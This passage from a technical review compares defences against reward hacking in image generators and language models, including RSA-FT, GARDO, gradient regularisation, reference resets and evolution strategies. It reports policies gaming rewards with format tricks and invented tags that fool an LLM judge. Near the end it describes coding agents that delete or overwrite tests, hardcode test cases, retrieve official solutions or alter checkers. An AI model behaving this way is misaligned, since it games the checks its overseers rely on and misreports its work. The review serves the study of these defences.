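The weight shift beat DRTune alone on every score at all three radii, even though the largest radius was 100 times the smallest. This supports Kim and Sim's claim that the method does not need careful tuning. The image shift was more sensitive to the radius. It improved all three scores only at 0.01, and at the other two radii its HPSv2.1 score was slightly below that of DRTune alone. Kim and Sim chose the radii on the same test prompts that they used for the final results, which may slightly inflate the results at the chosen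 values.

The weight shift at a radius of 0.01 scored higher than both shifts together on HPSv2.1 and PickScore, and slightly lower on ImageReward, so combining the two doesn't always beat using one. Kim and Sim do not state outright that they turned the image shift off when they varied the weight radius. If they left it on at 0.01, two runs with the same settings differed by 0.15 in HPSv2.1, and many of the differences in the table would be too small to interpret.

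The main SD3 table also misstates the gains in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward: the numbers in brackets are copies of those for SDXL. With DRTune on the HPD prompts, for example, the bracket gives an HPSv2.1 gain of 1.38, but the scores differ by only 0.55. The CVPR version contains the same mistake. The correct HPSv2.1 gains are 0.21 to 0.55 on SD3, compared with 0.86 to 1.54 on SDXL. On FLUX.1-dev, the largest generator, they are 0.16 and 0.26.

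The smaller gains on the larger generators may partly reflect less training. According to the appendix, SD1.5 trained for 2,500 iterations of 32 images, or 80,000 images in total, while the larger generators trained for 2,000 iterations of four images, or 8,000 in total. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised HPSv2.1 by less than a point on SD3 and FLUX.1-dev, so severe hacking had little chance to develop.

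### Fewer exploits or better optimisation

A defence can only reduce reward hacking in runs where it occurs. Kim and Sim call ordinary DRaFT and AlignProp mild cases of reward hacking because HPSv2.1 rose and the other scores fell. PickScore did fall below the original SD1.5's score for AlignProp on both sets of prompts and for DRaFT on DrawBench, but ImageReward rose in all three cases. Across the 18 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning lowered PickScore in seven, four of them on SD3, and never lowered ImageReward. In the other 11, neither score showed signs of reward hacking.

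The seven cases are the best evidence that RSA-FT reduces hacking, because it brought PickScore back above the original model's score in all of them. But the margin was sometimes tiny, such as 0.01 for both methods on SD3 with the HPD prompts.

RSA-FT also raised the proxy reward in every comparison, which makes it less certain that PickScore rose because RSA-FT removed exploits. On SD1.5, HPSv2.1 and PickScore usually rise together during successful training, so a method that optimised HPSv2.1 more effectively would raise PickScore too, even if it removed no exploits.

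A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. On SD1.5 with the HPD prompts, ordinary ReFL raised HPSv2.1 by 11.38 and PickScore by 1.41, or about 0.12 of PickScore for each point of HPSv2.1. AlignProp with RSA-FT had an HPSv2.1 score of 32.02, which at that rate corresponds to a PickScore of about 21.60. Its actual PickScore was 21.53, so its large improvement is about what better optimisation would produce.

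The same calculation favours RSA-FT on SDXL. Ordinary ReFL raised PickScore by 0.10 and HPSv2.1 by 2.29. Adding RSA-FT raised PickScore by another 0.42 and HPSv2.1 by only another 1.45. If RSA-FT had only optimised further along the same path, it should have added about 0.06 to PickScore. On SD3, ordinary fine-tuning lowered PickScore and RSA-FT raised it, so better optimisation alone doesn't explain that result either. The calculation assumes that PickScore rises linearly with HPSv2.1, but the results suggest that RSA-FT did more on both models than raise the proxy reward faster.

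Kim and Sim acknowledge that PickScore and ImageReward are useful checks only if their weaknesses differ from HPSv2's. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example in which training on HPSv3, a later version of HPS, produced an attractive picture that received a high reward but failed to follow details of the prompt. If PickScore and ImageReward also favour such pictures, their scores could rise while prompt-following got worse.

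Kim and Sim also tested a training reward that combined HPSv2 with PickScore and, in some runs, a model that scores aesthetics. RSA-FT again improved all three reported scores. Because PickScore was now part of the training reward, ImageReward was the only independent check, and it rose by 0.010 to 0.076.

### What people preferred

The human study avoids the problem of using one model to judge another. The 17 raters compared pictures from SDXL and SD3, fine-tuned with ReFL or DRTune. They chose RSA-FT's picture over the baseline's 57–65% of the time for visual quality and 57–68% of the time for matching the prompt.

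These preferences are at least as strong as PickScore predicts. PickScore was trained on pairs of pictures, so the Bradley–Terry formula can turn a difference in score into a rough preference rate. The gains on the HPD prompts imply that people would choose RSA-FT's pictures 54–60% of the time on SDXL and 51–52% on SD3. The human results are encouraging, but Kim and Sim say the study is too small to support firm conclusions. They do not report margins of error or how many pairs the raters saw. The study also left out AlignProp and DRaFT, so it does not show whether people noticed the hacking on SD1.5 or its removal.

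### Drift from the original model

One possible explanation is that RSA-FT works like a KL penalty, keeping the generator close to its starting point. Kim and Sim measured the generator's drift from that point with FID (Fréchet Inception distance), which compares two sets of images using features from an image-recognition network. A higher FID means the fine-tuned model's images differ more from the original model's.

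RSA-FT reduced FID from 76.36 to 48.70 for ReFL but increased it from 88.82 to 92.92 for DRTune. The ReFL generator earned a higher reward while changing its pictures less, as expected if RSA-FT prevented useless changes. RSA-FT also improved DRTune's scores without keeping its pictures closer to the original generator's, so the benefit cannot depend entirely on limiting drift.

The measurements are not very reliable, however. A related measure, KID, also fell for ReFL and rose for DRTune. But by FID, ordinary DRTune had drifted further than ordinary ReFL, whereas by KID, ReFL had drifted about seven times as far as DRTune. Kim and Sim do not say which generator they used or how many pictures they compared.

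### Comparisons that are missing

Kim and Sim did not compare the worst-case shift with random noise of the same size, so we cannot tell whether the direction of the shift matters or whether any small disturbance would help. In theory, random noise in so many dimensions should do almost nothing. If the noise worked as well as the worst-case shift, flattening the reward would probably not explain the improvement.

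The experiments also did not give each method the same amount of computation. RSA-FT roughly doubles the computation per iteration, but the ordinary methods ran for the same number of iterations. Training the ordinary methods for twice as long, as Foret and colleagues did when they tested SAM, would show whether RSA-FT is better than longer training. On SD1.5, where AlignProp had barely learned the reward, extra training might have closed some of the gap.

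There is also no comparison with a KL penalty or early stopping. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises early stopping because it ends training before a collapse without removing the cause. That is true, but early stopping takes so little compute that a defence requiring more should outperform it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends early stopping as a safeguard even when training on several rewards, because the extra rewards delay hacking without preventing it.

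The fairest comparison would plot quality against proxy reward for every method, because a single point for each would not show which offered the best trade-off. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) trained generators to render text and found that two fast methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, severely reduced picture quality. Flow-GRPO produced better pictures than the paper's own method but earned much less reward. Stopping the paper's method earlier, or giving the reward less weight, also improved the pictures and lowered the reward.

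### Penalising only the doubtful samples

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, do compare their defence with a KL penalty. They argue that the penalty is needed only for samples whose reward is wrong, and that applying it to every sample slows learning for no benefit. They identify doubtful samples by asking whether other reward models agree with the proxy:

1. The generator makes a batch of images, and the trainer works out what share of the batch each image beats on the proxy reward.
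2. The trainer works out the same share using two other models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, and averages the two results.
3. The image's uncertainty is the first share minus this average.
4. The trainer applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest uncertainty, which is about 10% of them.

For example, an image might beat 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two models. Its uncertainty is $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$, so it would probably receive the penalty. An image that beats 95% of the batch on all three has an uncertainty of zero, so training on it can move the model away from the original without penalty.

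GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy at least every 100 gradient steps. To keep the images varied, it gives more credit to good images that look different from the others in their group.

He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two rule-based rewards. One measured how accurately the generator rendered text (OCR), and the other checked the number, colour and position of objects (GenEval). They used HPSv3 and PickScore as checks. The runs in this table did not divide the advantages by their standard deviation, except possibly GARDO, for which the paper is not explicit.

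| Training | OCR reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | GenEval reward | HPSv3 | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 |
| GRPO, plain KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 |

Unlike most of Kim and Sim's baselines, the unpenalised runs show clear hacking. Their rewards rose sharply while HPSv3 and PickScore fell, and the pictures had blurred backgrounds and visual noise. GARDO matched the unpenalised runs' rewards while avoiding most of this damage. The plain KL penalty scored better than GARDO on HPSv3 and PickScore in both tasks, but its reward was lower. GARDO still lost some quality on GenEval, where its HPSv3 score was below the original model's.

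He and colleagues tested only one strength of the plain penalty in these runs, and stopped all the runs in each comparison after the same number of steps. A weaker penalty or longer training would have given a different balance. They partly address this by training with the plain penalty for longer in an experiment with DiffusionNFT. The plain penalty reached a GenEval reward of 0.72 after 400 steps, and 0.90 with an HPSv3 score of 10.04 after 1,200 steps. GARDO reached 0.95 with an HPSv3 score of 12.17 after 400 steps.

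GARDO also reports ImageReward and the aesthetic score as "unseen" measures. But it uses those two models to decide which images to penalise, which indirectly discourages images that they score poorly. HPSv3 and PickScore provide more independent evidence.

GARDO and RSA-FT should catch different exploits. GARDO can detect an exploit on a broad, flat part of the reward if the other models do not share the proxy's mistake. RSA-FT needs no other models, but it can respond only to exploits where the reward changes over a short distance. Kim and Sim say that RSA-FT is more robust without GARDO's extra components, but they did not run GARDO. He et al. trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the same generator and reward as in one of Kim and Sim's tests, but they used a policy gradient method instead of reward backpropagation, so the two sets of results do not show which defence is better.

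### Other explanations and remedies

No independent replication of RSA-FT seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several papers from that year offer explanations of reward hacking in image generators that do not involve sharpness.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) supports Wang and colleagues' view that GRPO's scaling of advantages causes hacking, and gives examples in which HPSv2.1 scores different pictures for the same prompt almost identically. He and colleagues' results suggest that the scaling is only part of the problem. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation, they recovered 13% of the loss in HPSv3 on the OCR task and 6% on GenEval. For PickScore, they recovered 40% of the loss on OCR and 29% on GenEval. The explanation also does not apply to the reward backpropagation methods that Kim and Sim studied,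 because they do not use group advantages.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that hacking in reward backpropagation comes from using the same reward for every denoising step, although early and late steps do different things. According to the paper, repeating one signal over consecutive steps encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. Kim and Sim's results on SD1.5 are consistent with this. AlignProp, which often trains a long series of consecutive steps, had the largest fall in PickScore, while DRTune, which trains steps that are spaced apart, had none. But the methods differ in other ways, and AlignProp's low reward suggests that it had broader problems.

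*GRPO-Guard* changes the limit that GRPO places on each update. According to Liu and colleagues, the ratio between a sample's new and old probabilities tends to drift below 1 during training, so a limit centred on 1 stops working properly. GRPO-Guard centres the limit on the average ratio instead. Its supplementary material (2026) includes a human evaluation and a comparison with a KL penalty, and it would be useful to test RSA-FT with both as well.

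Developers can also correct the reward for exploits they have already noticed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes reward models that encouraged generators to add unrequested, garbled text, and it adds a separate check for such text. For changes that are hard to judge from one picture, it compares the policy's output with the frozen original model's output for the same prompt. Such checks can penalise an exploit however broad it is, but only after someone has recognised it.

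## Experiments on language models

Few of the ordinary runs on image generators showed severe reward hacking, so RSA-FT had little to prevent, but some language models collapsed when Ackermann and colleagues trained them without protection. One model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. They tested gradient regularisation with rewards from a reward model, a rule-based check and a language-model judge. The models they trained had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and came from Pythia and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models.

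*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* first appeared in February 2026. The title later changed from "Prevents" to "Mitigates", which fits the results better, because gradient regularisation reduced the damage from hacking but did not remove all of it.

### Gradient norm and reward-model error

The first experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and the proxy reward model was trained on those labels. Because the gold model could also label new summaries, Ackermann and colleagues could check how accurate the proxy remained as the policy changed.

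They trained Pythia 1B with GRPO and tracked the gradient norm, the proxy reward, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current summaries, and the sharpness of the expected reward. To estimate sharpness, they shifted the weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in reward. They also replaced the KL penalty's reference model at regular intervals. After each replacement, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's loss all fell.

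Because this pattern repeated after each replacement, it is better evidence than the correlations Kim and Sim found in one image run. But the time since the last replacement could still explain all the changes. A quickly changing policy may have large gradients and also write summaries unfamiliar to the proxy, without either causing the other. The sharpness estimate is also rough, because 32 random shifts would mostly miss the few directions in which the reward curves most.

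A test on Qwen 2.5 0.5B gives more direct evidence, because it varied the strength of gradient regularisation. Stronger regularisation led to a lower Bradley–Terry loss on 4,096 pairs of summaries with gold labels. The loss fell below its value at the start of training with strong regularisation, but not with a KL penalty, whether or not the reference policy was replaced. This supports a causal link between gradient regularisation and the proxy's accuracy, although the loss is unaffected by an error that affects all of the policy's outputs equally.

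### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. This brings the KL penalty back to zero, so the policy can move further. *Scaling Up RL* used resets to stop the penalty from dominating the objective, but Ackermann and colleagues think they help for another reason. Ordinary gradient descent has a slight tendency to drift towards flat regions, mostly after the reward has stopped rising. If training runs long enough between resets for this to happen, the next round starts from a flatter region, where the proxy is more accurate.

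The experiments compared resets against a fixed KL penalty and against DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The win rates measure how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
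| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for the smaller model in each family and by 8 points for Pythia 2.8B, but made almost no difference for Qwen 1.5B. Resets also did little for DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model, and therefore no sharp reward peaks to avoid.

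A simpler explanation is that resets just weaken the KL penalty. In theory, each round multiplies the probability of an output by another factor of $e^{r/\lambda}$, so after $k$ rounds the best policy is

$$\pi_k(x \mid c) \propto \pi_1(x \mid c)\, e^{k\,r(x,c)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the original model. Five rounds with $\lambda = 0.3$ should therefore lead to the same policy as one long run with $\lambda = 0.06$. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed penalty that they tried matched resets. They also tried lowering the penalty in stages while keeping the original reference, which worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets.

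A weaker penalty therefore does not fully explain the benefit of resets, but these results do not show that flatness explains the rest. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets beat the staged penalty because resets keep the policy near the good region it has just found, while the staged penalty still pulls it towards the original model. Staying near that region could help whether or not it is flat.

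They also found that longer rounds usually gave a better trade-off between gold reward and distance from the original model. This fits the flatness explanation, but longer rounds also give the policy more time to find a good region to stay near.

### Replacing the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm

The next experiments added the gradient penalty explicitly and removed the KL penalty. The policies learned to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final answers against reference answers. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training.

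| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size. It beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points on the two smaller models and by 6.4 points on the largest. Every method used early stopping, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the advantage.

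For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. The table above gives the results of the second repetition.

| Repetition | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Second | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Third | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

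Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every repetition, by 2.2 points on average. Changing the starting policy and reward model made a much larger difference, shifting each method's win rate by roughly 12 to 20 points between repetitions. Resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacking is less common when the reward model is accurate, so gradient regularisation helps less. That is plausible, but three reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

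Gradient regularisation also reached its stopping point sooner than the KL penalty, after 22, 9 and 17 minutes compared with 30, 41 and 20. Its higher learning rate may be part of the reason. Of the three learning rates tried for each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the highest worked best for gradient regularisation, so an even higher one might have improved it further.

### How carefully the methods were tuned

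The largest improvement on AlpacaFarm is at 3 billion parameters, where Ackermann and colleagues tried the fewest settings. They tested one value of $\gamma$ and two strengths of the KL penalty, compared with three and five on the smaller models. Testing only one $\gamma$ probably put gradient regularisation at a disadvantage, but the KL penalty might also have done better with a wider search. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they report 0.03 as the best $\gamma$, although they list only 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as tested values.

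They varied $\gamma$ and the step size $\varepsilon$ separately on that model and found the results fairly predictable. They used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ in every experiment. In the preference experiments, they had to tune $\gamma$ for each model, as they did the strength of the KL penalty.

The explicit penalty may have done worse than a KL penalty on TL;DR. The only win rates for it on this task come from tests of design choices on Pythia 1B, with one run per setting. These tests compared three ways of computing the gradient at the shifted weights:

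| Answers used for the second gradient | $\gamma = 0.0003$ | $\gamma = 0.001$ | $\gamma = 0.003$ | $\gamma = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old answers | 48.7% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% |
| Old answers with importance sampling | 52.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 42.9% |
| New answers from the shifted policy | 53.0% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The best result, 58.4%, is below the 62.2% that the same model reached with a fixed KL penalty and far below the 78.1% it reached with resets. Ackermann and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The comparison is not conclusive, because the runs may have differed in length or other settings, but it is a reason to doubt that gradient regularisation beats a KL penalty on every task.

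Generating new answers fits the theory about flat maxima most closely, yet it did worse than reusing old ones in three of the four settings. Ackermann and colleagues blame the extra randomness in the gradient. Alternatively, the penalty may help for some reason other than flattening the expected reward.

The 58.4% win rate may also be partly luck. With all the weights perturbed instead of only those in the transformer blocks, the win rate at $\gamma = 0.001$ fell to 49.1%, but it barely changed at 0.0003 or 0.01.

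### Format rewards on GSM8K

The GSM8K experiments used a reward with a maximum of five points. A correct answer earned up to two, and the other three depended on format, such as arranging the tags correctly and giving a whole number as the answer. A wrong answer in perfect format could therefore earn three points out of five. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the training with a language-model judge in place of the correctness check. The February preprint gives these accuracies on test problems:

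| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 46.7% | 72.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.3% | 72.4% | 26.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 50.9% | 75.7% | 42.8% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, gradient regularisation improved accuracy by 4.2 and 2.8 points over no regularisation, while the KL penalty slightly lowered it. The unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on format, which is easier to learn than arithmetic. With gradient regularisation, the policy followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. Ackermann and colleagues consider this excessive focus on format a kind of reward hacking, even though neither part of the reward is faulty on its own.

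Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a more severe version of the same problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy during training fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 86.4% before training to 72.0% at the end.

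Yuan and colleagues solved this by adjusting the reward weights during training, giving more weight to whichever reward was lagging. Accuracy on MATH-500 then reached 86.6%. They did not test gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues did not test a smaller format reward, which would be a simple alternative to compare with gradient regularisation, since format accounts for three of the five points on GSM8K.

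### Fooling the judge

The judge was Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct. The trainer converted the judge's grades to scores between 0 and 2 and kept the same format rewards. Without regularisation, the policies of both sizes ended at about 2% accuracy.

The difference in accuracy between training with the rule and training with the judge roughly measures the damage from hacking. For the larger policy, accuracy was 71 points lower with the judge without regularisation, 17 points lower with the KL penalty and 8 points lower with gradient regularisation. The smaller policy lost about 45, 18 and 8 points. Part of the loss may come from a less precise reward rather than hacking, since a small judge will sometimes misgrade an honest answer.

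The unnecessary brackets and invented tags may have led the judge to misgrade answers partly because its instructions use tags to separate the problem, the policy's answer and the correct solution. Extra tags could make the judge misidentify where the policy's answer ends. Ackermann and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, removing unexpected tags from answers before judging them might prevent much of the hacking with almost no extra work.

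The 2% accuracy may also exaggerate how much mathematics the policies forgot. The smaller model scored only 3.0% before training but 46.7% after training with the rule, which suggests that it mainly had to learn to format answers so that the checker could read them. A policy that fills its output with strange tags may sometimes calculate the right answer but fail the same check.

The gradient norm rose when the hacking began, so a developer who has no correct answers to compare with could treat a sudden rise as a sign of hacking, at least for sharp exploits.

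Ackermann and colleagues took cautious strengths for both penalties from their preference runs rather than tuning them for these experiments. They tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation and with no regularisation, but do not mention doing so with the KL penalty. A better-tuned KL penalty might have narrowed the gap, though 12 points on the larger policy and 16 on the smaller one are a lot to make up.

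They also tested better judges as an alternative, training the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with judges of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Training with gradient regularisation and the smallest judge took 84 minutes and worked about as well as training with the largest judge and no regularisation, which took 88 minutes. For this task, the penalty could replace a stronger judge but did not save much time.

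### Why a trick that works everywhere spreads

Brackets and tags probably fool the judge on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied why this matters, using a tiny transformer that multiplied single-digit numbers. For each of 64 problems, their checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the checker's total number of errors constant.

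Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share after training averaged 16%, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%.

This difference arises because the model uses the same weights for all the problems. A wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem becomes slightly more likely on the others. If it earns no reward there, training makes it less likely again, but if it does, training reinforces it. The size of the update also mattered. With a learning rate three times higher, the share of wrong answers rose by about 60 percentage points when the same wrong answer earned a reward on every problem.

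Li and colleagues did not test gradient regularisation, and their model is far smaller than any practical language model. But their results suggest that defences should be tested against exploits that work on every prompt, because these spread most readily during training. The results also make the judge results somewhat more impressive, since gradient regularisation limited the hacking even at a higher learning rate than the one used with the KL penalty.

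### Hard questions on MATH

Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct on MATH with a rule-based reward. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without regularisation and to 57.6% with gradient regularisation. They did not run this experiment with a KL penalty. They then divided the test questions into five groups by how well the original model did on questions of the same topic and level.

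| Original model's accuracy | Start | No regularisation, step 250 | No regularisation, step 1,000 | Gradient regularisation, step 250 | Gradient regularisation, step 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
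| Above 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

After step 250, the unregularised policy improved only on the easiest of the five question groups, while the policy with gradient regularisation improved on all five. Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularised policy as hacking a rule-based reward by focusing on easy questions.

Ordinary over-training seems a simpler explanation. The biggest fall was 2.3 points in the second-easiest group, which is hard to explain if the policy was concentrating on easy questions. The hardest group fell by only 0.9 points, although it started from a lower score. A correct answer also earns the same reward on a hard question as on an easy one, so a policy that gets worse on four of the five groups is not exploiting the correctness check.

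Accuracy on the training questions would help show whether the policy was overfitting. It was if training accuracy kept rising in every group while test accuracy fell. In that case, a penalty that favours flat solutions might help for the same reasons that SAM helps image classifiers.

Hacking could still have occurred through the format part of the reward, which gave up to one point for features such as numbered lists, bullet points and words like "First" and "Finally". If the format reward rose as accuracy fell, the MATH result would resemble the one on GSM8K. Ackermann and colleagues do not report the format reward separately for MATH, so the improvement, though useful, is weak evidence about reward hacking.

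### An independent test with a loophole

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularisation and SAM against an exploit they built into the task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

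| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (ten) | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation and SAM delayed the hacking but did not stop it. After one pass through the data, both policies had at least twice the true reward of the ordinarily trained policy. After two passes, all three policies had a true reward of zero. This matches the earlier calculation that a gradient penalty does little once a policy uses an exploit consistently.

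The last row of the table shows Deng and colleagues' own method. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions. The method preserved almost all of the true reward, but it requires clean training data, which gradient regularisation does not.

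It may also only delay hacking. If their batch size counts individual answers, two passes take about 190 steps. They report that the versions with five and ten directions stayed free of hacking until step 200, so a longer comparison might look less favourable.

Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and do not say how they chose the strength of gradient regularisation. They used the same learning rate for every method, twice the rate Ackermann and colleagues used with gradient regularisation. Different settings might have delayed the hacking for longer. Even so, the result contradicts the word "Prevents" in the original title of Ackermann and colleagues' paper and shows that a defence can look successful if the run ends too soon.

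### Larger models and coding agents

As of October 2026, there seem to be no published tests of gradient regularisation as a defence against reward hacking in language models larger than 3 billion parameters, or in coding agents that tamper with tests. The existing results do not show how its benefit changes with model size. On AlpacaFarm, its advantage over the KL penalty was largest for the largest model, but that comparison had the least tuning. Larger policies may also find exploits that a half-billion-parameter model could not carry out.

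Coding agents' exploits differ from the formatting tricks on GSM8K. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents that change or delete tests, write special cases for the test inputs, or end a program early and signal success. Others search the project's files for the official solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes similar shortcuts, such as retrieving the original fix or altering the program that checks the agent's work.

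Many of these exploits probably lie in flat regions of the reward. For example, deleting a test works however the agent words the command, and the same trick may work on many tasks. Gradient regularisation might slow the agent in learning the trick, but the loophole experiment suggests that the agent would still learn it eventually.

Developers currently rely more on repairing the environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on its model, describes turning early examples of hacking into training data, removing traces of the solution from the agent's files, and searching for further exploits before training. The search found many exploits that the developers had not seen and that their existing clean-up did not cover. *The Verification Horizon* warns that such preparation is not enough alone, because agents discover new shortcuts as they improve. A defence that does not require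 developers to know the exploit in advance would therefore be valuable if it worked.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a suitable setting for testing gradient regularisation. Models in this setting can overwrite the function that tests their code, while a separate evaluation determines whether the code is correct. Some models replaced the function with one that did nothing, and others wrote incorrect tests that matched their incorrect solutions. Comparing long runs that use gradient regularisation with runs that use a well-tuned KL penalty could show whether gradient regularisation prevents this tampering or only delays it.

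## Random weight noise and weight averaging

Evolution strategies (ES) shift the weights in many random directions, whereas SAM and gradient regularisation shift them in one chosen direction. ES scores each shifted copy of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. It replaces GRPO instead of adding a penalty to it, and it needs no backpropagation. In one small experiment, ES avoided a form of reward hacking that GRPO sometimes learned, but it is unclear whether the weight noise was the reason.

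### One round of evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. A first version of the paper appeared in September 2025. Each round has four steps:

1. The trainer draws $N$ noise vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$, each with an independent standard normal value for every weight, and makes $N$ copies of the policy with weights $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$.
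2. Each copy answers the same prompts and receives a score $R_i$.
3. The trainer standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives $Z_i$.
4. It adds the score-weighted noise to the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a model has one weight, and noise values of 1.2, 0.4, −0.5 and −1.1 lead to scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The standardised scores are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the average in the formula is 0.87. The weight rises because the copies with positive noise scored higher.

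Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks used 10,000 or more. To save memory, they stored the random seed for each copy and regenerated the noise when needed. They restarted the random number generator at every layer, so the noise in different layers was partly correlated. In preliminary tests, they found no significant difference between this and fully independent noise.

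The copies used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. Each copy therefore gave one fixed answer to each prompt, so any difference between the copies' scores came from the weights.

### The averaged reward that ES climbs

ES follows the gradient of the reward averaged over noisy weights:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \int R(w)\,p_\theta(w)\,dw,$$

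where $p_\theta$ is the density of a Gaussian centred on $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Only the density depends on $\theta$, and its gradient is $p_\theta(w)\,(w-\theta)/\sigma^2$. Since $w-\theta=\sigma\epsilon$, this gives

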